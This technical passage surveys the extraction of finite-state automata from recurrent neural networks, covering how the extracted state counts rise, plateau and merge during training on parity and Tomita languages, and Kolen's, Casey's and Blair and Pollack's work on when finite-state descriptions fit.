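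For the six-unit network, the correct ten-state machine appeared with two, three and four intervals per unit. For one of the ten-unit networks, it appeared only with two. The other minimised machines were all different, and most had more than 100 states. The number of states after minimisation can therefore vary with the number of intervals, even when a network fits its whole training set. Giles and colleagues picked the ten-state machine because it was small and appeared most often, and only then checked it against the language.

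### Agreement between grid sizes

Two machines belong to the same equivalence class if they give the same output on every string, which means they reduce to the same minimal machine. Giles and colleagues noticed that every machine seemed unique before minimisation, even when two had the same number of states. But among networks that had learned their language, the machines that shrank to the same size formed one large class, which included machines from networks with different numbers of hidden units and different starting weights. According to Jacobsson, the same group showed in 1992 that the machines extracted during successful training eventually become equivalent to the correct automaton.

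Two machines with the same number of states can recognise different languages. Tomita 4 and Tomita 5, for example, both need four states. A monitor should therefore compare the minimised machines themselves.

Jacobsson also describes how Omlin, Giles and Miller (1992) used these classes to judge whether a network would generalise. They extracted machines with finer and finer grids, and took it as a good sign if all the machines fell into one class. This requires no test set, so every labelled string can be used for training. The reasoning is that a well-trained network has tight, well-separated clusters of hidden states. A finer grid may split a cluster into several cells, but minimisation merges them because they respond the same way to any later input. If the hidden states are spread out, each grid is likely to group together different sets of states that respond differently, so the extracted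 machines differ.

Agreement between grids can still mislead a researcher who tries only a few. The stuck network from the earlier examples gives the parity automaton with two or four intervals per unit, but the faithful machine with three. A researcher who tried only two and four would get the same automaton both times, even though it doesn't describe the network.

Agreement between grids also doesn't show that the extracted rule is correct. A network that only outputs the last symbol, and whose states form two tight clusters far apart, gives the same machine on every grid. The test is useful only for a network that also fits its training data.

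Omlin and Giles provide some indirect support for the test. Their comparison between the smallest machines that fitted the training set and the other machines that fitted it also covered training sets of more than 300 strings. The table shows the average error on random strings of 1,000 symbols:

| Training strings | Networks | Smallest machines | Other machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7.7% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
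| 1,000 | 4.6% | 0.02% | 4.4% |

The larger machines have almost the same error rates as the networks. Omlin and Giles suspected that large machines overfit the training set, making them a poor guide to the unknown language. But the larger machines may instead be reproducing the networks' mistakes on long strings, a possibility that matters more for monitoring. Similar error rates don't prove this, because the errors could fall on different strings. Settling it would require a string-by-string comparison. If the larger machines are reproducing the networks' mistakes, choosing the smallest machine at each checkpoint would hide faults that the disagreement between grids had revealed.

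### Compression after perfect accuracy

Merrill and Tsilivis studied how the number of extracted states changes after a network has stopped making mistakes. They trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units for 22 epochs on each Tomita language, using 100,000 strings of 100 symbols and giving the correct answer after every symbol. Every network reached perfect accuracy on a development set of 200-symbol strings within one or two epochs, so nearly all of their measurements come from after learning. They don't report the rise that Giles and colleagues saw, possibly because one epoch contained about ten million labelled prefixes and any rise could have ended before the first checkpoint.

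Extraction needed fewer strings after 20 epochs than after 2. The number of extracted states, counted at every epoch, also changed during training. For Tomita grammars 1 to 6, the count before minimisation tended to fall gradually, with some sharp upward spikes, and the minimised count eventually reached the correct number. But for Tomita 7, the algorithm didn't always find the correct machine, even at the end of training.

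Training continues to bring redundant hidden states together after accuracy can no longer improve, which Merrill and Tsilivis call "implicit merging". With the default κ, their algorithm merges two states only if the angle between their hidden vectors is less than about 8 degrees. If training narrows the angle between two vectors from 10 degrees to 5, the number of extracted states before minimisation can drop by one even though the network's answers haven't changed. If the angle later widens to 9 degrees, the number can go back up, which might explain some of the spikes.

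The minimised count fell for a different reason, which is mainly that the networks became easier to extract rules from. Any two states in a minimised machine are distinguished by some string, so a machine with too many states must misclassify some strings. The networks made no mistakes on the development set, so the extraction probably introduced most of the extra states early in training. For example, if the algorithm fails to merge a state at the end of a branch, the machine has no next state there and rejects every continuation.

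Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a similar effect using clustering instead of state merging. When they stopped training after five consecutive epochs of perfect validation accuracy, the extracted machines had many states and took a long time to minimise. With a limit of 1,500 seconds, extraction succeeded for 4 of 10 LSTMs and 3 of 10 simple recurrent networks, compared with 6 and 5 after longer training. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the large machines at the earlier stopping point agree with Merrill and Tsilivis's results.

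The cause is uncertain. Merrill and Tsilivis offer three explanations, all of which they describe as speculative:

- The weights keep growing, which saturates the hidden units. In the limit of infinitely large weights, a simple recurrent network is a finite automaton.
- Training may have two phases, in which a network first fits the data and then compresses its representation of them.
- The effect may be related to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training set.

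Weight growth has the most direct support, because they measured it in their own networks. However, it would also make the merging algorithm more reliable, since the guarantee for κ depends on the units being close to saturation. A researcher could separate the two effects by training on a language with a known automaton and measuring the hidden states without extracting an automaton from the network. The hidden states for strings that lead to the same automaton state should move closer together during training, relative to the distances between hidden states for different automaton states.

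### More recent measurements

The number of extracted states can depend heavily on the extraction method when a network is imperfect. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained 3,600 networks and extracted machines from them with both clustering and L*. On Tomita 5, which needs four states, L* returned more than 200 states for some LSTMs, GRUs and second-order networks, while clustering returned fewer than ten for most random seeds. They also stopped training a separate set of networks once validation accuracy passed 85 per cent. L* failed to produce valid machines from the LSTMs and GRUs in this set for Tomita 3 and 7, while clustering still gave relatively stable results.

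Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the better method for partially trained networks. This is reasonable for recovering the language, but it doesn't follow for monitoring what a network has learned. For each network, they extracted five machines by clustering and kept the one that did best on the validation set, which favours machines close to the true language even when the network isn't. They also scored the machines on accuracy rather than fidelity, so some of L*'s extra states may represent real mistakes by the network.

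*DeepDFA* (2024) reports a similar problem on Tomita 6. None of the networks in its L* experiments reached 100 per cent accuracy on this language. Every extracted machine had at least 42 states, and some had hundreds, although the language needs only three. Since L* is designed to represent every mistake the network makes, a high count doesn't necessarily mean that the network is far from learning its task.

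The most recent state count for a recurrent network comes from van Rossem and Saxe, and the number of states in their parity network also rose and then fell. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) tracks training without counting states. It follows the hidden states of networks that learn to imitate random processes with two to five unseen states. During training, the networks first settle at a single point, then become unstable for a time, and finally move around stable loops, kept in motion by random input. A coarse partition would probably give one state at the beginning, but the count for a loop would depend heavily on how the partition divided it.

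### How to read the curve

An invented example makes the possible changes easier to see. Suppose a network learning parity follows a different rule at each of five checkpoints, and the extraction is perfectly faithful each time:

| Checkpoint | Rule | States before minimisation | States after minimisation | Accuracy on 4 symbols | Accuracy on 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always "even" | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
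| 2 | last symbol | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | stuck after the third 1 | 4 | 4 | 94% | 54% |
| 4 | parity, counting 1s in a cycle of four | 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | parity with two states | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

A rise in the minimised count, as between the first three checkpoints, suggests that the network has begun to treat more histories differently. Some of these distinctions may be useful and others mistaken. The count could also rise because the researcher used a finer grid or more strings, training had added new examples, or a hidden state moved slightly and crossed a boundary. Running a distinguishing string on both saved networks helps to tell a real change from an artefact.

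A plateau in the number of states suggests that the network has learned a stable rule, particularly if several grid sizes give the same machine. But the count may have stopped rising because it reached a limit, such as the number of cells, the number of clusters or the time allowed for L*. The rule can also change while the count stays the same. The second and fifth checkpoints both have two states after minimisation, so a curve plotted from those two alone would be flat, even though one network outputs the last symbol and the other computes parity.

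A fall is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the network has improved or that it has got worse. Between the third and fourth checkpoints, the minimised count halves as the network stops making a false distinction and learns the task. If the network later went back to answering "even" every time, the count would fall again, from two to one, because the network had lost a distinction it needed. Only accuracy distinguishes these two falls. Such setbacks are possible even when the loss is low. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which trained recurrent networks and other controllers on binary arithmetic, notes that performance on long inputs need not improve steadily during training, and that a low training loss doesn't guarantee a correct algorithm.

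If the number of states before minimisation falls but the number after minimisation does not, as between the last two checkpoints, the network has probably grouped its hidden states more tightly without changing its answers. Hidden states that move across a grid boundary can also lower the first number, so the fall is stronger evidence of tighter grouping if it appears with several grids or values of κ.

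Accuracy stays the same in two of the example's four changes. The first two networks both score 50 per cent, although only the second responds to its input, and the last two both score 100 per cent. The first of these changes could help a monitor, since it shows that a network has begun to use its input before its accuracy improves. It is less clear whether compression at the end of training is useful in practice. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that it may make a network more robust, but their networks were already perfect on strings of 200 symbols when compression began. Running the early and late checkpoints on strings of a million symbols, as Oliva and Lago-Fernández did with their trained networks, would show whether the more compressed network is also less likely to drift.

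## Why states multiply and then merge in the streaming parity task

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted a machine at every epoch and developed a theory of why its states should merge. Their parity network is therefore the clearest case of the number of states rising and then falling, which Giles and colleagues saw in 1991.

### From a tree to a finite machine

The network had a linear output layer and one recurrent layer of 100 ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and otherwise output 0. Van Rossem and Saxe trained it on all 2,046 strings of 1 to 10 symbols, so mistakes on longer strings were not penalised. They used plain gradient descent on the mean squared error for 1,000 epochs, in batches of 128. They set the initial weights to a tenth of a standard scale and used no regularisation.

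To extract a machine, they ran the network on every training string and made each resulting hidden state a state of the machine. They treated two hidden states as one if they were closer than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the hidden states. This method needs no grid or clusters, but the number of states still depends on the cutoff.

At the start of training, the machine had few states and random outputs. Small weights shrink each symbol's effect on the hidden state at every later step, so strings with the same ending lead to nearly the same hidden state. The machine then grew into a complete tree of 2,047 states, one for every string plus the start state, which amounts to a list of memorised answers. It gives the right output for every training string, but an eleventh symbol leads to a hidden state that training has never adjusted.

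Once the training loss had reached zero or nearly zero, states began to merge. They kept merging until every transition led to an existing state, which made the machine finite. The loss on longer strings, which had barely changed until then, dropped suddenly at every tested length at the same time. It also went to zero on strings of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in the training set.

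This fits with a result for larger recurrent models. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago and Gu (2025) exposed models trained on sequences of length 2,000 to a wider range of hidden states for only 500 extra training steps, and the models could then handle sequences of length 128,000. In van Rossem and Saxe's network, merging had a similar benefit without special training, because long strings then led only to hidden states that training had already covered.

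### Why hidden states with the same future attract

The strings 11 and 0110 both contain two 1s, so the correct outputs after them are the same for any continuation. Suppose their hidden states are close together, and the network gives the right output for 11 but not yet for 0110. The output changes smoothly with the hidden state, so moving the hidden state for 0110 towards the one for 11 also moves its output towards the right answer. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull the two states together, even though the loss doesn't reward sharing a state.

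Van Rossem and Saxe express this in equations by adapting a model of two interacting points from their earlier paper on ordinary networks, *When Representations Align* (2024). They assume that the network is flexible enough to move each hidden state and adjust each output freely. Let h₁ and h₂ be the two hidden states, and let N be the number of continuations that the training set contains for both strings, including the empty one. If the hidden states are close, the network's outputs after continuation i differ by roughly

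dy_i = J_i (h₂ − h₁),

where the matrix J_i is the slope of the output, meaning how strongly it depends on the hidden state. When the required outputs agree, the loss for the pair has two parts. One is the error of the pair's average output, and the other is an eighth of the average of |dy_i|². Gradient descent can reduce the second part by moving the hidden states together or by flattening the slopes.

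It does both at once, and the outcome depends on which reaches zero first. Let D be the squared distance |h₂ − h₁|², and let S be the average of |dy_i|² divided by D, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to the hidden state. Van Rossem and Saxe's equations imply that

D − K·S

stays constant during training, where K = N·τ_y/τ_h. Here 1/τ_h is the effective learning rate of the hidden states and 1/τ_y that of the output maps. N appears because each slope affects only one of the N terms in the average loss, whereas the hidden states affect all of them. With more continuations, the slopes change more slowly and the hidden states do more of the moving.

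For example, suppose D starts at 4, S starts at 1 and the two learning rates are equal. With N = 2, the constant is 4 − 2 = 2. Training stops when S reaches 0, with D at 2, so the hidden states stay apart but the outputs don't depend on the difference between them. With N = 10, the constant is 4 − 10 = −6. D reaches 0 while S is still 0.6, so the states merge.

The general formula also covers pairs whose required outputs differ. Let T be the average squared difference between the required outputs. The final squared distance is

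D_final = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B), with A = D(0) − K·S(0) and B = K·T,

where D(0) and S(0) are the starting values. (Van Rossem and Saxe write A_high for A and A_low for the square root of B.) D_final is zero only if T is zero and A is not positive. Suppose the ten continuations in the example required opposite outputs, written as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then T = 2, B = 20 and D_final is about 2.4, so the states stay apart.

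Another training method gives some evidence that the required outputs matter in this way. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) trains a network's memory without sending gradients back through every step. When the task was to retrieve one value from a long sequence, many histories collapsed into a few memory states. The memory kept the shape of a tree when the task was to copy a string, because every history required a different output later. Since a tree is the right solution for some tasks, a monitor shouldn't treat it as proof of memorisation.

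### When two states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe convert the requirement that A be negative into a rough condition on the strings and the initial weights. Let G be the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between two hidden states, and assume G is below 1. Let m be the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n the length of the shortest continuation. The starting squared distance D(0) is then roughly proportional to G^m, and the starting sensitivity S(0) to G^n. Putting these into A < 0 and collecting the constants gives

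C < N·G^(n−m),

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's architecture. Two states merge if this holds and all their required future outputs agree.

For example, suppose N = 100, C = 5,000 and n = 0. The condition is then that G^(−m) exceeds 50. If G = 0.5, this first happens at m = 6, because 2⁵ is 32 and 2⁶ is 64. If G = 0.9, it first happens at m = 38. No training string has more than 10 symbols, so with G = 0.9 no states merge and the network keeps its tree.

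The example holds N fixed, but in the training set N falls as strings get longer. Two strings of 6 symbols have 31 continuations within the limit of 10 symbols, while two strings of 10 symbols have only the empty continuation. N roughly halves with each extra symbol, so N·G^(−m) grows with m for strings of equal length only if G is below about a half. The small initial weights in the experiment probably kept G well below a half.

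The condition implies that mergers should appear only above some string length, and only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe's measurements agree with both predictions. Among pairs of strings with the same future outputs, mergers began only once m passed a threshold. When they varied the amount of data and the initial weight scale, every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. Networks with enough data and small enough initial weights learned a finite machine, while the others kept a full tree.

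The condition implies that a network that has only memorised its training strings might learn the rule if trained with more data or smaller initial weights. Researchers can't use it to predict where the boundary between memorising and learning the rule lies, because C is unknown.

### Why redundant states remain

The length threshold explains why the final machine had far more than two states. In the example with G = 0.5, each string of up to five symbols keeps its own state, which makes 63 states including the start. If all longer strings with the same parity merge, they add two more, for a total of 65. This machine computes parity for strings of any length, because after six symbols it only moves between the two merged states. Minimisation would reduce it to two states.

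The experiment left more redundant states than this. Even above the threshold, some pairs with the same future outputs never merged, perhaps because their hidden states never came close enough to interact. Van Rossem and Saxe conclude that redundant states are a normal result of learning, and that different animals may learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm. Networks trained from different random weights should also differ in this way.

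### Why the states spread apart first

The model so far only allows the hidden states of two strings with the same required outputs to move closer together, so it doesn't explain why the machine first grows into a tree. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this growth to the two hidden states changing at different speeds during training. The network applies the same weights once for every symbol, so a change in the weights acts ten times on a string of ten symbols and twice on a string of two. The hidden state of the longer string should therefore move faster.

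A simplified example shows how this can separate two states before they merge. Suppose two hidden states start at 1.0 and 1.1 and both move towards 3. At each training step, the first covers 5 per cent of its remaining distance and the second 20 per cent. The gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.92 after 5 steps because the second state moves faster. As the first catches up, the gap falls to 0.15 after 50 steps and 0.01 after 100.

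The original equations can't represent this, because they describe each pair relative to its moving midpoint, which forces both states to move symmetrically. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore wrote a second version with a fixed reference point and solved it numerically. Pairs with the same required outputs first moved apart and then merged, but only when their learning rates differed. This version becomes less accurate as the states drift away from the reference point.

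The trained network showed the same pattern. Mergers that began with a clear separation were more common between strings of very different lengths. A count of the pairs further apart than the cutoff showed that pairs with the same future outputs accounted for the whole drop in the number of states.

### How strong the evidence is

All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged had the same required outputs on every possible continuation. This is weak evidence for the theory, because a good fit to the training data would produce nearly the same result. In parity, two strings require the same future outputs exactly when they require the same output now. Two strings that share a hidden state get the same output from the network, so a merger between an even string and an odd one would have caused a training error, and the network had almost none. The length threshold and the sharp boundary are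 better evidence, because fitting the training strings doesn't require either.

Van Rossem and Saxe also tested two simpler objections. The first is that all the hidden states might have moved closer together, bringing many pairs within a fixed cutoff, but the average distance between hidden states never decreased during training. The second is that the equations assume nearby hidden states, while pairs move apart before they merge. Using 100 random pairs, they compared the linear term in the equations with the largest term left out. For the pairs that merged, the linear term was on average at least ten times larger throughout training.

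Van Rossem and Saxe also saw a similar pattern on tasks from randomly generated automata with one to seven states, and in networks with tanh units instead of ReLU units. The pattern remained but was noisier when they put a sudden jump in the output function, which breaks the assumption of smoothness.

Merrill and Tsilivis suggested that growing weights might cause the mergers they saw by saturating hidden units, that is, pushing them towards their limits. Saturation can't be the only cause of mergers, because van Rossem and Saxe's states merged in a network with ReLU units, which have no upper limit. It may still contribute in networks with tanh units.

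Van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge that their theory covers only two nearby states at a time and ignores interactions across the whole network, as well as the effects of a particular architecture, regularisation and noise. It also treats the hidden states and output maps as independent, although in a real network they share weights. Training used random batches, which add noise, so noise may have helped the states merge in the experiment even though the equations do not include it. They add that an automaton may be an incomplete description when the data are more complex or continuous.

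There is no full theory yet. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study a family of tasks in which a network combines a sequence of operations, with parity as the simplest case. They prove the order in which a two-layer network learns the parts of such a task, but call a similar theory for recurrent networks a major open challenge.

### Whether a finite machine must be correct

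Van Rossem and Saxe argue that once the learned machine is finite, it must match the task's automaton if the training set contains every string up to a certain length. They set this length at the number of states in the task's automaton, which is two for parity. That is not always long enough. The stuck network from the earlier sections has a four-state machine that gives the right answer on every string of up to three symbols but fails on 1111.

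*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) proves that, for a learner with a limited number of states, there is a training length beyond which a perfect fit guarantees the right answer on longer inputs. This length grows with the number of available states, because the learner can use spare states to count steps through short inputs and then answer differently on longer ones.

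For parity, a safer requirement is that every state of the learned machine can be reached by some string shorter than the longest training strings. The training set then covers every transition, so a machine that fits it must switch its output on every 1 and keep it on every 0. The example machine with 65 states meets this requirement because six symbols can reach any of its states and the training strings have up to ten. The stuck machine would meet it only if the training set included strings of four symbols, and its mistake would then show on 1111.

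### Whether merged states stay together

Merged hidden states are very close but not identical, so they could still drift apart on long strings. No one seems to have directly replicated van Rossem and Saxe's experiment so far, but several recent papers have studied this problem in other recurrent networks.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, added noise to the hidden states of trained networks and measured how the resulting error changed. In tanh networks, the error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. These networks, trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols, stayed accurate on parity and two harder tasks up to length 1,000, the longest tested. ReLU networks also stayed accurate up to that length on the hardest task. This supports the view that ordinary nonlinear networks can keep merged states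 together.

Affine networks behave differently. Their next hidden state is a linear function of the current one plus a term that depends on the input. Many efficient modern designs are affine. Chung and colleagues prove that if an affine network represents the task's states exactly, it can't correct errors in the directions that separate those states. This is because any input sequence that returns every state to where it started must also return any such error unchanged.

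They also point out that parity is a weak test of error correction. Suppose h is 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd", and reading a 1 changes h to 1 − h. If h is 0.01 instead of 0, the next 1 moves it to 0.99, and the 1 after that moves it back to 0.01. The error changes sign but never shrinks, and the answers stay correct. So a network can succeed on long parity strings without correcting its errors, which makes van Rossem and Saxe's tests on random automata more valuable.

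A network that fails on long strings can still contain a correct automaton. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained an affine design on parity sequences of 32 symbols. Its accuracy was perfect at that length but fell to chance by the 512th symbol. Howe then set the additive input term to zero without retraining, and all five networks became accurate at the 512th symbol. The additive term had made the hidden states drift, while the rest of the network had learned parity. A machine extracted using distances between hidden states would probably keep gaining states on long strings and miss the network's two-state rule.

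When Howe started the network from an exact solution with the additive term at zero, training made the term grow, and accuracy at the 512th symbol fell back to chance. So further training doesn't always simplify a network's states, and a monitor should keep checking the network after the machine extracted from it has become finite.

Tests on moderately long strings can also miss a failure. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) tested recurrent networks on languages that automata define over infinitely long sequences. The networks generalised perfectly or almost perfectly on 92.6 per cent of the tasks. On two tasks, they were perfect on shorter test sequences, but their accuracy began to fall at lengths of 300 and 345 and dropped sharply to 50 per cent. Both networks' validation accuracy had been unstable during training, which could have served as a warning.

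Random test strings may also be too easy. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, networks learning binary addition could still improve on structured inputs, such as numbers that repeat a single digit, after their performance on random inputs had levelled off. Van Rossem and Saxe used random strings to measure validation loss during training. For parity, it would also be useful to test a long run of 1s and a single 1 followed by thousands of 0s, since both could reveal slow drift.

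### The comparison with transformers

Van Rossem and Saxe also looked for mergers in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes all the symbols of its input in parallel and uses attention, a set of weights that control how much each position draws on the others. The researchers trained a single-layer transformer to subtract numbers modulo 96 and held back 60 per cent of the possible examples for validation.

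Every 250 epochs, the researchers counted distinct states in the transformer's hidden layer and attention matrix. The attention patterns first multiplied and then merged, much like the hidden states of the recurrent network. The transformer's hidden states showed no clear mergers, and in a second experiment on modular addition their number kept rising. The value matrix, another part of the attention mechanism, showed a weaker sign of merging, and the key matrix showed none.

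These counts are less reliable than those for the recurrent network. Van Rossem and Saxe set the cutoff at 1.25 times the largest distance between states at the start of training. With a much higher or lower cutoff, they counted either a single state or every possible state at every epoch. The task also had a fixed length, so it couldn't show whether merging attention patterns helps a transformer with longer inputs.

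Even when states merge in a transformer, the effect is different. In a recurrent network, the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next symbol, so mergers create transitions back to existing states. A transformer has no such step from one hidden state to the next. Marchetti and colleagues describe earlier proofs that transformers can simulate many automata through algebraic shortcuts, without computing the states one after another. A transformer that computed parity this way would not need to give 11 and 0110 the same hidden state.

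## When a finite-state description is wrong, and what else can be tracked

Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network became a finite-state machine, but an extraction method that uses finitely many regions returns one for any network, whether or not the network behaves like one. A monitor therefore has to check whether a finite-state description fits, and needs something else to track when it doesn't.

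### Kolen's two objections

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, argued in 1993 that extraction methods can return "illusory finite state descriptions" of recurrent networks.

A finite-state description can be wrong because hidden states that start close together may not stay close. Kolen used a network with three hidden units and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of its first unit, and started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, the points were still close together and all gave the output B. At the seventh step, they fell on both sides of the output boundary for the first time, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network settles. An extraction method that treated the thousand points as one state would find that this state leads to several others, so the extracted machine would look random even though the network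 is deterministic.

A finer partition only postpones the problem. Another of Kolen's examples is the rule x' = 2x mod 1, which doubles a number and drops the whole part. Suppose the output is 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The outputs from 0.2 and 0.201 first differ after nine doublings, and those from 0.2 and 0.200001 first differ after 17. Making the regions a thousand times smaller delays the difference by only eight steps here.

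Kolen's other objection is that the choice of regions can change the kind of machine as well as its size. In one example, an observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn produces a run such as rrrlll, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one, and slower wheels produce longer runs. The runs from wheels of every speed form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because it would have to count any number of r's. A machine with a stack can recognise the language, so it is context-free. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the runs look like rrrccclll and a stack is no longer enough. The language is now context-sensitive, a more complex class, although the wheels haven't changed.

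The wheel is weaker evidence against extraction than it first appears. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different left-right runs, which a finite automaton can list, so the harder languages arise only from pooling many wheels. Jacobsson notes another weakness, suggested by Peter Tiňo. A wheel moves continuously, so the observer divides up time as well as space, whereas a recurrent network already runs in steps. Jacobsson still accepts that different partitions of a continuous space can give different results. But the thesis argues that real data are always finite, so some automaton will fit them, and the useful question is how closely the extracted machine approximates the network.

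Kolen also recognised that the objection matters less to someone who only wants an automaton for a task and will then throw the network away.

### Casey's guarantee

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, gave the main theoretical reply. Casey proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden space to mimic the smallest automaton for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online text on networks and automata, explains the result in terms of regions. Each automaton state i has its own region X_i of the hidden space, and no two regions overlap. If the automaton moves from state i to state j on symbol x, then

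f(X_i, x) ⊆ X_j,

so the symbol sends every point of one region into the other. Hidden states may spread apart within a region, but they can't end up in the wrong one.

The result requires the network to be robust, meaning that it still gives the right answers when a little noise disturbs its hidden state at every step. Noise also limits the number of states. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with values between −1 and 1, and noise can shift the value by up to 0.01. Noise can then move two values that are 0.02 apart to the same point, after which the network can't treat them differently. At most 100 values can all be more than 0.02 apart, so the network can't reliably use more than 100 states. Casey's paper concluded more generally that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof was flawed, and *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can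 Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) supplied a corrected one.

The theorem also supports the grid method of Giles and colleagues. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, explains that a finite number of cells is always enough to separate the regions of a robust network. But this result doesn't show how many cells a particular network needs, or whether the network is robust.

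### A test that refines the grid

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, developed a test for whether a network behaves like a finite automaton. They start with two regions, "accept" and "reject", and repeatedly split any region from which a symbol leads to more than one region. If the process ends because no region needs splitting, the resulting automaton reproduces the network exactly. If the network's language is not regular, meaning that no finite automaton recognises it, the process should go on for ever.

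On a computer the process always ends, because the hidden space has to be approximated by a finite grid. Blair and Pollack therefore run it on two grids and compare the largest machines. Similar sizes suggest a regular language, while a much larger machine on the finer grid suggests a non-regular one. They tried this on networks with two hidden units, which had learned Tomita's original short lists of training strings:

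| Language | Epochs | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| Tomita 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| Tomita 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Tomita 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| Tomita 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tomita 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

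Five of the seven networks seem to have learned a non-regular language that fit their training strings. Those for Tomita 4 and 6 became regular with more training, but those for Tomita 2, 3 and 7 were still non-regular after 10,000 epochs. The machine for Tomita 5 got smaller on the finer grid, which suggests that the network was regular but the coarser grid had blurred its states. The network's hidden states formed no obvious clusters, so a plot of them would have been misleading.

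Blair and Pollack stress that the test provides evidence rather than proof. Their results may also be due more to sparse training data than to recurrent networks in general, since a short list of strings is compatible with many languages. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* also used short training strings, but its networks often classified every test string correctly at lengths of up to 1,000 symbols.

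An extracted machine that keeps growing can still contain useful information. From the first few splits of the Tomita 2 network, Blair and Pollack could tell that it rejects every string ending in 1 and accepts every non-empty repetition of 10. Both statements hold for strings of any length, even though no finite automaton describes the whole network. Some tasks also require the network to learn a non-regular language. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe recurrent networks that learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages.

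### Why half-trained networks are the hard case

Casey's theorem applies to networks that already perform a finite-state computation robustly, on strings of any length. Training rewards correct answers only on the training strings, so a network can fit all of them before the theorem applies.

Blair and Pollack examined their Tomita 4 network just before and after its language became regular. After 371 epochs the network had learned its training set, but its language was not regular, and extraction on the 500 × 500 grid gave machines of up to 2,564 states. One epoch later, the same procedure stopped after three steps with the correct four-state machine. The weights had moved a distance of only 0.004. A plot of the number of states would have shown a dramatic fall while the network's answers on its training strings hardly changed.

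A half-trained network can still be easy to describe. The stuck network from earlier sections gets parity wrong, but a four-state automaton describes it exactly. The theorem requires only that the network follow some finite-state rule, even a wrong one. But someone monitoring training doesn't know in advance whether a network at an early checkpoint follows a wrong rule reliably or follows no finite-state rule at all. Extraction could produce a large, puzzling machine in either case. In 2006, Jacobsson described it as an open problem to tell whether the partition is poor or no automaton fits the network.

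### Do hidden states cluster by automaton state?

Most extraction methods assume that hidden states with the same future lie close together. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), using 59 regular languages with known automata. They trained 1,416 networks of four designs and kept the 1,350 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. They then ran each network alongside the correct automaton and labelled every hidden state with the automaton's state at that moment.

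To measure how well a cluster matches the automaton, they use its entropy:

ambiguity = −Σ_q p_q log_n p_q,

where p_q is the share of the cluster's hidden states that carry the label q, and n is the number of automaton states. For parity, a cluster containing only "even" hidden states scores 0. A cluster that is 90 per cent "even" scores 0.47, and an equal mixture scores 1.

The results mostly support the assumption, but they depend on the method. Logistic regression, which uses the labels and draws flat boundaries between them, separated the automaton states perfectly in 91 per cent of the networks. K-means, which doesn't use the labels, found perfect clusters in 58 per cent when it had eight clusters for each automaton state. Its average ambiguity at this setting was only 0.018, but the worst network scored 0.67. Mean shift did best, with perfect clusters in 1,331 networks, but it sometimes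 used about 1,500 clusters for 2,500 hidden states, so it was hardly grouping them.

GRUs gave the clearest clusters and simple networks with ReLU units the least clear. Muškardin and colleagues suggest this is because ReLU outputs have no upper limit, whereas tanh outputs gather near −1 and 1. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, left ReLU networks out of a comparison of extraction methods for a similar reason. Marzouk also conjectures that automata approximate a network best when its weights limit how far each step can push two hidden states apart. If that is right, extraction would work best in networks whose hidden states do not spread apart in the way that worried Kolen.

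The most relevant finding for monitoring is that ambiguity fell as accuracy rose during training. The rank correlation was −0.87 for a simple recurrent network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.9 for a GRU. This fits the idea that half-trained networks are harder to partition, but doesn't establish it, because the labels used to measure ambiguity come from the correct automaton. A half-trained parity network might, for example, output the last symbol and have two tight clusters. On long strings, each cluster would contain "even" and "odd" histories in equal numbers, so the ambiguity would be 1 even though the network is a two-state automaton and extraction would work perfectly.

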